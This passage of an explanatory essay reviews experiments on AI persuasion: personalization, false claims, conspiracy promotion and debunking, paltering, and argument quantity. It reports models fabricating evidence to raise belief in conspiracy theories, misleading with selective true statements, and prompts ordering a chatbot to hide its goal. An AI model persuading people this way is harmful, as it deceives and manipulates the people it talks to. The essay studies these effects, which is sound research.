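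The 81% figure also combines two changes, since it compares an AI that had data with humans who had none. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the data. The P value for this comparison was 0.04, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 117%. Only 150 people debated each version, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the data made almost no difference or a very large one.

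Salvi and colleagues also found that participants' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had argued for, except when they debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data. The shift may occur because people partly persuade themselves when they have to defend a position. The data might therefore have helped GPT-4 to counteract this shift more than to win people over.

Humans did no better with personal data, but they had to read and use it without any extra time. Participants recognized GPT-4 about three times out of four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its side. But these beliefs don't explain the result, because GPT-4 with personal data still had a 70.2% advantage (17.8% to 146.0%) after adjusting for them.

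### What did GPT-4 do with the data?

The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 used the data to choose better arguments or to exploit people's weaknesses. Salvi and colleagues compared the language of the debates, including measures of analytical thinking, emotional tone and apparent sincerity. GPT-4 wrote very similarly with and without personal data. Either way, it relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

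Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. In a debate about school uniforms, for example, it might raise the cost of clothes with an unemployed parent and classroom discipline with a teacher. Both could be good reasons. But GPT-4 might also have played on a parent's shame about money, and an analysis based on counting words could miss that if the tone stayed calm. The researchers call the process "a very open question."

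To test whether GPT-4 used personal data to find better reasons or to exploit listeners psychologically, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the participants' profiles to judge the arguments, then tell them who each listener was. If the data had led GPT-4 to better reasons, the judges should then find those reasons relevant. Researchers could also give the model only weak arguments. If personal data made these as persuasive as strong ones, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

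### Much larger experiments found a small effect

In their 2025 project on British political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization on a far larger scale. They used three methods:

- adding personal information to the model's prompt
- fine-tuning models on conversations, about half of which included personal information
- giving that information to the reward model that chose between candidate replies

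Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points across the three methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it. Telling models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, more than five times as much.

The average combines 11 estimates, which range from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The two highest, 0.89 and 0.94, came from the Llama models that used the reward model, so personal data may be slightly more useful to a system trained to predict what will persuade each person. But in the third experiment, which used commercial models, the benefit was smaller with the reward model (0.35 points) than without it (0.77).

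The personal information was also not the same throughout. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's opening rating and written reasons for it, which is belief tailoring. The trained methods in the later experiments added nine other items:

- age
- gender
- education
- ideology
- party
- political knowledge
- trust in AI
- confidence in the opinion
- importance of the issue

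The 0.43-point figure therefore covers both kinds of tailoring. The most precise single estimate, 0.62 points (0.23 to 1.01), came from giving GPT-4o only people's ratings and reasons.

Even a model given no personal information at the start could read and respond to what participants typed, over an average of seven turns. The experiment therefore measured the value of knowing someone's reasons in advance, which is probably much smaller than the value of answering them at all. That would explain the apparent conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where answering a believer's own reasons appeared to matter a lot.

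Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such small benefits fit theories in which people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways. Their 2026 experiments offer some further support. Of the 14 listener characteristics they checked, including demographic, political and psychological ones, only initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly made a difference to AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the position at first and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to move toward it.

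This is indirect evidence, because every AI in those experiments used the same information-based approach. Older and younger people could respond equally well to that approach but differently to an appeal to fear or loyalty.

### Donation appeals for the right and the wrong person

Caffier and colleagues tested whether personalization affects behaviour, though only a 10-cent bonus was at stake. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans saw six social media posts for cancer research charities. They could keep the bonus or divide it between themselves and the charities. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half, with a limit of 280 characters.

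The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each post was generic, personalized for the reader's group, or personalized for a very different group. For instance, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. The researchers didn't tell participants which posts were personalized, so the experiments tested the effect of the personalized content itself, not of being told it was personalized.

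In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, while posts aimed at the wrong group raised less. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21).

That gain is poor evidence that GPT-4.5 had become better at using personal data, because the second experiment reused the model's posts from the first. The human posts were new, and this time members of the public had written the personalized ones for people like themselves and could win a bonus for raising the most money. Their knowledge of their own group may have contributed to the gain, which combines human and AI posts, although there was no clear difference between the two.

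Participants' ratings give little reason to think that personal data made the AI more persuasive. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts at 4.93, and its posts written for the wrong group at 4.55. An appeal aimed at somebody else therefore puts people off, but a good generic appeal seems to do nearly as well as one written for the reader. Personalizing could even make a campaign's posts less persuasive if its data are unreliable.

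### Adding a person's values to the same conversation

Demographic data may be too crude to show what would persuade someone. A summary of the person's values should come closer to a psychological lever, and Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested one in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026). Their two experiments involved 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-4 Turbo tried to change their minds shortly before the 2024 election.

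In the information-tailored version, the model received the participant's claims about fraud and reasons for believing them. The values-tailored version, used only in the first experiment, added a summary of what the participant had written about their values. The prompt told the model to fit its arguments to those values without making it obvious that it knew them. Under definitions that require manipulation to be hidden from its target, this concealment would count against the values-tailored version even if the arguments were sound.

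The team found no significant difference between the information-tailored and values-tailored conversations. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. Compared with a message that rejected their claims without giving reasons, the information-tailored conversation lowered this rating by 3.7 points and the values-tailored one by 2.8. The two conversations lowered participants' confidence in their own claims about fraud by 4.1 and 2.2 points, respectively.

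The values summary had no detectable benefit, and the estimates slightly favor the version without it. Their margin of error is more than 2 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Because both versions responded to people's own reasons, the experiment also can't show how well an appeal to values would work in place of facts. But it isolates the effect of the psychological profile better than most studies do, since the model had the same information about participants' beliefs in both versions.

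### Why did the debate experiment find more?

One possible reason is that Salvi and colleagues used an older model, and newer models may make such a strong generic case that personal data can't improve it much. But Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results, if anything, suggest the opposite. Personalization added 0.77 points for the commercial models in their third experiment and only 0.06 for the weaker, openly available models in their first. Other work with GPT-4 also found little benefit. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) notes that aligning GPT-4's persona with its audience brought only limited gains on average in a comparison with political campaign professionals.

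The debate format is a more plausible reason. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal data it was not clearly more persuasive than a human. When a debater has room for only a few arguments, choosing the right ones matters more. In a seven-turn conversation, a model can try several arguments and see which ones the person responds to.

However, the donation posts were just as short, and personalization didn't improve the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. So if the format explains the difference, short messages can't be the only reason. Having to defend an assigned side against an opponent may also matter, but nobody has tested this by giving the same model the same data in both a debate and an ordinary conversation.

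Chance is probably a large part of the explanation. With 150 people per version, the benefit of personal data had to look large to reach statistical significance, so a significant result is likely to overstate the true effect. The rough interval of 2% to 117% also includes very small benefits, which would be compatible with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured much more precisely. Together, the experiments suggest that the personal data tested so far give a model a small advantage on average, which could still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people.

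In the debate experiment, GPT-4 had only six demographic facts about each person, and the models in the later political experiments often had more, so the kind of data doesn't explain why the debate experiment found a larger effect from personalization. Salvi and colleagues expected personality traits and moral values to make personalization more powerful, but the values summary in the election experiment did not have that effect.

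More intimate data might let a model exploit people psychologically. None of these experiments gave a model someone's debts, medical history or months of private conversations, or told it to search such data for personal weaknesses. This information could reveal that a person is lonely or desperate for money, which their age and party would not. Using it might also strongly affect only a few people, which would be easy to miss in an average across thousands of survey participants.

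## Does AI persuasion depend on the claims being true?

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, and using personal data seems to add little. This would be reassuring only if claims had to be true to persuade, and an invented figure about child deaths, for example, can look just like a real one. Researchers have studied whether truth matters by checking the claims that persuasive models make and by having models argue for theories that are almost always false.

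### More persuasive models made more false claims

In their 2025 experiments on British political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each of the models' claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning them on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not detectably change how persuasive they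 were.

The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. That is about 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9. (The slightly different figures in the July 2025 draft, 22.1 claims and 29.7%, give 6.6.)

The number of accurate claims rose too, from about 5 to 16, so roughly two-thirds of the additional claims were accurate. The extra persuasion could have come from the true claims, the false ones or both.

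*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), concludes that persuasion and accuracy seem to trade off. That describes what happened to the models, but it doesn't mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither of the large 2025 studies claims they are.

### Are false claims a cause or a by-product?

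False claims might cause the extra persuasion, because a model that can invent evidence can invent exactly the evidence that would support its case. They might also be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones, and the listener may be responding to the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors are a by-product. When they told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 0.3).

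This is a weak test because the model hardly changed its behaviour. About 75% of its claims were accurate under the ordinary prompt and 73% when it was told to fabricate. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, so few extra errors would barely have affected the result.

The third 2025 experiment offers another clue. The information prompt made all four of its models less accurate, but by very different amounts.

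| Model | Extra claims with the information prompt | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | −5.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | −9.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | −16.2 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | −28.4 | 2.8 |

Grok-3 added the most claims and lost the most accuracy, but its persuasive effect rose less than GPT-4.5's or the newer GPT-4o's. If false claims were driving the persuasion, Grok-3's effect should have risen the most. However, four models are too few to show much, and they differ in other ways.

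The researchers also compared conditions statistically and found that those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, and if anything were less persuasive. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of agreement, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. The estimate from the start of the first experiment was far more negative, but that comparison included tiny models that made many mistakes and were probably poor persuaders for other reasons too.

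### How far can automated fact-checking be trusted?

All of these results depend on language models' judgments of what is true. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their model's ratings of 198 messages with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84. Lin and colleagues tested their model, from the search company Perplexity, on 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average ratings of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62.

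The automated checkers agree with professionals about as well as professionals agree with each other, but they are less reliable on disputed material. Perplexity's model scored a true article above an untrue one about 97% of the time when all three professionals had given an article the same verdict, and 79% of the time when they had disagreed.

A high correlation also shows only that a checker ranks claims in roughly the right order. A checker that scored every claim too low could still correlate well with professionals while greatly overstating the number of errors. The 2025 results give some reason to worry about this. Between the second and third experiments, the share of accurate claims rose from 70% to 81% for GPT-4.5 and from 80% to 89% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gap between the two models stayed fairly similar, so comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy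 than any single error rate.

Error rates from different studies are even harder to compare, because researchers set different thresholds. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as inaccurate if it scored 50 or less, while in the conspiracy experiments described below, a claim counted as false only if it scored below 40.

### Chatbots for one side made more errors

Accuracy can also depend on which side a model argues for. In the 2024 US presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy, on a 0–100 scale, than the pro-Harris chatbot's, although the researchers had told both to stick to facts. The chatbots for the more right-wing candidate were also less accurate in Canada, by about 3 points, and in Poland, by about 6. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two sides of the psychedelics question.

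The American gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. The pro-Trump replies scored an average of 49 points lower on accuracy. That overstates the gap for a whole conversation, because the pro-Trump chatbot in the experiment was least accurate in its opening message and improved as it went on.

A politically biased fact-checker could have produced the same pattern. To test this, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, they agreed with every verdict, although seeing the verdict first may have influenced them.

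Vargiu and Nai suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in the information the models have. If a model has less accurate material supporting one candidate, it will probably make more mistakes when arguing for that candidate.

The errors did not make the pro-Trump chatbot more persuasive than the pro-Harris one. Participants who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot became 1.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Trump, while those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. This difference could be due to chance, and the candidates differed in many ways besides the accuracy of their chatbots.

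### Arguing for and against the same kinds of theory

A better test is to randomly assign people to hear a case for or against something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

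Choosing people who were unsure made the comparison fair. If the researchers had tried to convince sceptics and dissuade believers, any difference might have come from the people instead of the arguments. The experiments had no control group, so the results only compare participants before and after the conversation. In similar experiments, control groups changed very little.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the researchers allowed it to make up evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance.

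The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one.

Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5 in the first experiment. They also reported learning more new information from the arguments for the theories, and their trust in AI rose more after those arguments. The researchers suggest that the debunking chatbot seemed more adversarial because it had to challenge an idea that people already found partly believable.

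These experiments changed both the conclusion and the evidence, so they don't show how persuasive the same case would be if it rested on true claims instead of false ones. The third experiment comes closer to showing this.

### What happened when the model had to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments.

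| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60% and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. The reduction was partly due to the model not following its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote a theory, the model made no real attempt to do so. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

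By a rough calculation, disobedience accounts for about 3.2 points of the 7.3-point reduction (from 11.9 to 4.6). The other 4.1 came from the model being less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the 14.8% of conversations in which the model disobeyed and rose by 4.6 points overall, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest.

The result is promising but less secure than those of the first two experiments. The researchers did not register a plan for the third experiment, although it followed their registered plan for the second and changed only the model's instructions. They also recruited a new sample instead of randomly assigning people to a constrained or unconstrained model. Its participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. However, debunking worked about equally well in all three samples, which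 makes it less likely that the third group was harder to persuade.

### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the truth constraint, the model raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Most of its claims were also accurate when it promoted theories in the earlier experiments. In the quarter of those conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. With the truth constraint, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter.

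Suppose someone is unsure whether the US government keeps alien spacecraft at Area 51, a military site in Nevada. A chatbot could truthfully tell them that the CIA didn't openly acknowledge the site until 2013, that strange aircraft flew from it, and that officials gave the public false explanations for some sightings. If the chatbot left out that the aircraft were American spy planes, a fact-checker who assessed each sentence would still find nothing wrong.

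Persuaders may use true but misleading statements mainly when they can't lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which humans and language models argued for true or false positions. False statements appeared in 51% of the models' conversations and misleading ones in 37%. But only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%, contained misleading statements without any false ones.

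That figure is uncertain because judges often disagreed about what counted as misleading, more than about any other category. This disagreement is also a problem for anyone trying to limit paltering. A rule against misleading selections of true statements is harder to check than a rule against false ones, because it requires a judgment about what a fair account would have included.

### GPT-5.2 mostly refused, but three other models did not

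The fourth experiment tested four newer models on 1,272 people. The researchers left the safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when instructed | False claims when instructed to promote | Change in belief when instructed to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
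| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people who were supposed to hear a case for the theory ended up believing it less. A developer can evidently build a capable model that behaves as if it had a truth constraint, but the other three developers had not.

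Among the three models that complied, those that made a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. Claude had the lowest share of false claims and the largest effect, while Gemini had the highest share and the smallest effect. This fits the view that inventing evidence isn't what makes a model persuasive, although Gemini also complied less often.

Some of these false claims may only state the theory the model was assigned to defend. The researchers counted every checkable claim that supported the assigned side, including direct statements of the theory, so a model that argues for a false theory will make some false claims even if it invents no evidence.

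### Where the truth still has an advantage

These experiments suggest that people respond to apparent evidence, and that a case full of falsehoods can persuade them as much on average as an honest one. They do not show that truth makes no difference to persuasion, and it can still help in other ways.

Debunking may be better at producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of the group who heard a case for the theory. Debunking led a few people to abandon their theory, while promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might be true. The rating scale probably explains part of this difference. Participants started at an average of 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

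The stronger evidence comes from corrections. After hearing a case for a theory, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

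In the fourth experiment, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, but their beliefs stayed lower. So people gave up their change in belief when its basis turned out to be false and kept it when the basis was mostly true, as we would expect if they were responding to apparent evidence and cared whether it was real. If the chatbots had worked only by exploiting some bias, correcting the facts should have made much less difference.

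But the corrections came under ideal conditions. They followed immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and came with a warning that the first chatbot had probably misled that person. Few people would get such a correction outside an experiment. The study also measured belief only right after the correction, so some of the false belief may have returned later.

Debunking a theory also had more effect than promoting it on what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a pretend social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, they raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in favour rose by less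 than 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

Debunking affected posts even among people whose beliefs it had not changed, perhaps because they became more cautious about looking foolish in public. Nobody posted anything for real, so the effect on real posts could be smaller.

### Can listeners tell when a claim is false?

None of these advantages requires people to notice false claims during the conversation, and they seem to be very bad at it. In their 2026 experiments comparing AI with skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means the error rate accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's suspicions.

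Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken the correlation, but probably not by much. If its ratings were as reliable as in the 2025 validation, correcting for the mistakes would raise the correlation only to about 0.06.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion and were equally linked to people's sense that they had learned a lot. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims alone explained 75%.

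This conflicts with the third experiment of 2025, in which additional inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to persuasion. Neither study randomly assigned the errors, so models or people that made more false claims may also have differed in how well they argued. Researchers could test which result is right by giving people the same argument with some of its true figures replaced by equally plausible false ones.

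People can learn to distrust a model that has misled them, as they did in the quiz experiment, but a single conversation gives them little chance to do so.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it. Their choices can make a large difference. When models were given the same instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

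## Is a flood of claims evidence, or a way of overwhelming people?

Chatbots that make more factual claims generally persuade people more, and people can barely tell the true claims from the false ones. People might be weighing each claim as a reason, in which case the only danger is in what they are told. Or a large number of claims might impress or exhaust them, regardless of what the claims say.

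### Four explanations

In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Suppose a chatbot gives Maya 30 claims in favour of the 20 mph limit instead of five:

- Each claim may add a reason, so 30 claims give her more grounds to change her mind.
- More claims may raise the chance of including one that matters to her. She might ignore 29 of them and be won over by the one about pollution.
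- The number may be a heuristic cue. She notices how much the chatbot has to say and assumes that the case is strong.

They also suggest that long, rapid messages give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back. Their unrestricted models made nearly six claims per reply. If Maya disputes one, the other five go unanswered, and the next reply adds about six more. Debaters call a deliberate version of this a Gish gallop.

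If people respond to the number of claims itself, or give up objecting, bad claims would work about as well as good ones. Persuading people this way would be psychological exploitation as defined earlier. If people weigh the claims, they are at least responding to apparent evidence.

### How far should five claims move someone?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a set of claims is worth as evidence. It works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, *L*: the probability of seeing that evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. When the pieces are independent, their ratios multiply:

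odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 20% chance that lower limits reduce serious injuries. If they do, injuries fall in two-thirds of the cities that adopt them. If they don't, injuries still fall in one-third of those cities, for other reasons. A report that injuries fell in a randomly chosen one of these cities then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five such reports multiply her odds by 2⁵ = 32, from 1:4 to 8:1, so she should now be 89% confident.

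So a large change of mind after several modest claims can be rational, but the calculation depends on the claims being independent, true and fairly chosen.

Claims overlap when they tend to be right or wrong together. If the five places were neighbourhoods in two cities, and results within each city always matched, Maya would have two pieces of evidence instead of five. Her odds should then rise by a factor of 4, which would bring her probability to 50%.

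If she can't tell which claims are false, every claim is weaker evidence, including the true ones. Suppose the chatbot invents a success 30% of the time and otherwise reports honestly on a random city. It will report a success with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.77 if lower limits work, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.53 if they don't. Each claim's likelihood ratio drops to about 1.44. Five claims then multiply her odds by about 6.1, so she should end up 61% confident that lower limits work.

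Selective reporting can mislead people far more, even when every claim is true. Suppose the chatbot searches 20 cities for five where injuries fell. It will almost certainly find five if lower limits work, but also about 85% of the time if they don't. The likelihood ratio for all five reports is therefore 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, so Maya's confidence should rise only to 23%.

| Where the five reports come from | Effect on Maya's odds | Confidence afterwards, from 20% |
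|---|---|---|
| Five cities chosen at random | × 32 | 89% |
| Random cities, with successes invented 30% of the time | × 6.1 | 61% |
| Neighbourhoods in only two cities | × 4 | 50% |
| Five successes picked from 20 cities | × 1.18 | 23% |
| Every success found in 20 cities | ÷ 1,024 | 0.02% |

In the last row, Maya knows that the chatbot checked 20 cities and reported all the successes, so she can infer that the other 15 were failures. The same five sentences can be strong evidence for or against lower limits, depending on what the chatbot left out.

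### The economics of choosing what to show

Economists call this problem selective disclosure. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who chooses which data to reveal to a receiver, who can't check whether anything is missing or how much data the sender started with. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are better than they are, then reveal enough data to resemble what the receiver would expect if the claim were true.

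In Maya's case, a clever chatbot would mention about one failure for every two successes, because she would expect that pattern if lower limits worked. A few admitted drawbacks are therefore poor evidence that a case is balanced.

In this model, having more data helps the sender even if the data reveal little about the truth. A language model has far more material to choose from than a canvasser. Good evidence partly protects the receiver, because some results are hard to find by searching unless the claim is true. If injuries almost never fell by 90% without a lower limit, even a hand-picked example of such a fall would be informative.

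Listeners can also learn from how weak a speaker's evidence is. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) model a listener who expects a persuader to use the strongest evidence available. A mildly favourable argument can then backfire, since it suggests that the speaker had nothing better. This model explained people's judgments in the experiments better than the alternatives. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) includes a related inference in a model of political advertising, where voters add up the evidence they remember and also draw conclusions from the politician's choice to tell a story instead of disclosing evidence.

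People discount a chatbot's claims when someone explains what it is doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 British adults and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no further disclosure, and another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

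Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions disclosed. The chatbot was the same each time, so about half the shift depended on people not knowing those instructions. They already knew a campaign was behind the conversation, which was a good reason to expect one-sided evidence, but most apparently didn't fully allow for it.

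The disclosure revealed several things at once, so some people may have been reacting to the fact that something had been hidden from them instead of adjusting for how the claims had been selected. In *Just the Facts*, a simple warning that the AI would try to change people's minds had no detectable effect.

### Three arguments or nine?

In Petty and Cacioppo's classic 1984 experiment on the number of arguments, students read a case for introducing comprehensive exams at their university, containing either three or nine arguments that were strong or specious. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) give examples in *“Top 10” reasons*. One strong argument was that the exams would earn the university the highest rating from a national accrediting board. A specious one was that requiring exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

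Some students read that the exams might start the following year, and others read that they would start in ten years, long after they had left. Three strong arguments were more persuasive than nine specious ones when the exams could affect the students, but less persuasive when the students had nothing at stake.

This suggests that the number of claims works as a cue for people who have little reason to think hard. Some participants in the political experiments were probably in that position, since they were paid to discuss a policy the researchers had chosen.

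However, *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it, so a "strong" argument in this research is not necessarily sound. An invented statistic that nobody can check would easily meet this definition. The careful students in 1984 were therefore good at rejecting arguments that looked bad, but they may not have been good at detecting false ones.

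Other experiments have had less consistent results. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, compared six arguments with two. Six were more persuasive to people who expected to discuss the topic later, but not to those who didn't. If people mainly used the number of arguments as a shortcut when they weren't paying attention, the opposite should have happened. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that compared nine arguments with three and made students care by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It found no significant main effect.

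The study behind the classic result has "hardly been replicated," according to the description of *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a Radboud University project that began in June 2026. The project is testing the advice based on that study, which is to use strong arguments with motivated audiences and many arguments with unmotivated ones. The researchers plan two exact replications, two approximate ones and a combined analysis, and expect to finish in 2029.

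### When extra arguments backfire

Adding arguments can make a message less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues compared real "top 10" lists from public campaigns with shortened versions that kept only the strongest reasons. Among 34 smokers, those who saw the two strongest reasons to quit rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those who saw all ten, including better-smelling clothes. Among 107 students, a list of three reasons to vote also produced stronger intentions to vote than the original ten.

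The researchers think people average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up. When they asked 34 other people to imagine designing the smoking campaign, 88% chose the longer list. These samples were small, but *The paradox of argument strength*, by Obermaier and Koch, also concludes from four experiments on political and health topics that weak arguments undermine strong ones.

If that happened in conversations with chatbots, a model making 37 claims should do worse than one making its best 12. In the 2026 experiments, the model making 37 did better. Perhaps its extra claims were about as good as the rest, or people didn't compare claims that arrived several replies apart. They also may not have been reading closely. In a third experiment by Weaver and colleagues, on reasons to exercise, the longer list put off people who enjoy thinking hard but made no clear difference to those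 who don't.

### Is it a mistake to go by the number?

Relying on a cue can be rational. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. "An expert supports this" is a premise, just as a statistic is. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* how people might learn to treat length the same way. If the strong cases people have seen usually came with longer and more detailed arguments, they can reasonably assume that a long message is a strong one.

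The length of a case is evidence for it only if bad positions are harder to argue for at length. For a human campaigner they often are, because finding many plausible reasons for a poor policy takes work. A language model can do it in seconds. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o could raise belief in mostly false conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it. When a chatbot can make an equally long and plausible case for either side, the length of its case has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

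Maya would therefore be right to change her view a lot if the claims came from separate sources, she had reason to trust their accuracy, and whoever chose them wasn't trying to win the argument. If she knows only that there were many claims, she should hardly change it. She can check this by asking the chatbot for the best case against the lower limit. If it produces 30 equally good claims, she can't learn anything from the number on either side and has to compare what the claims say.

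### How the explanations fit the AI experiments

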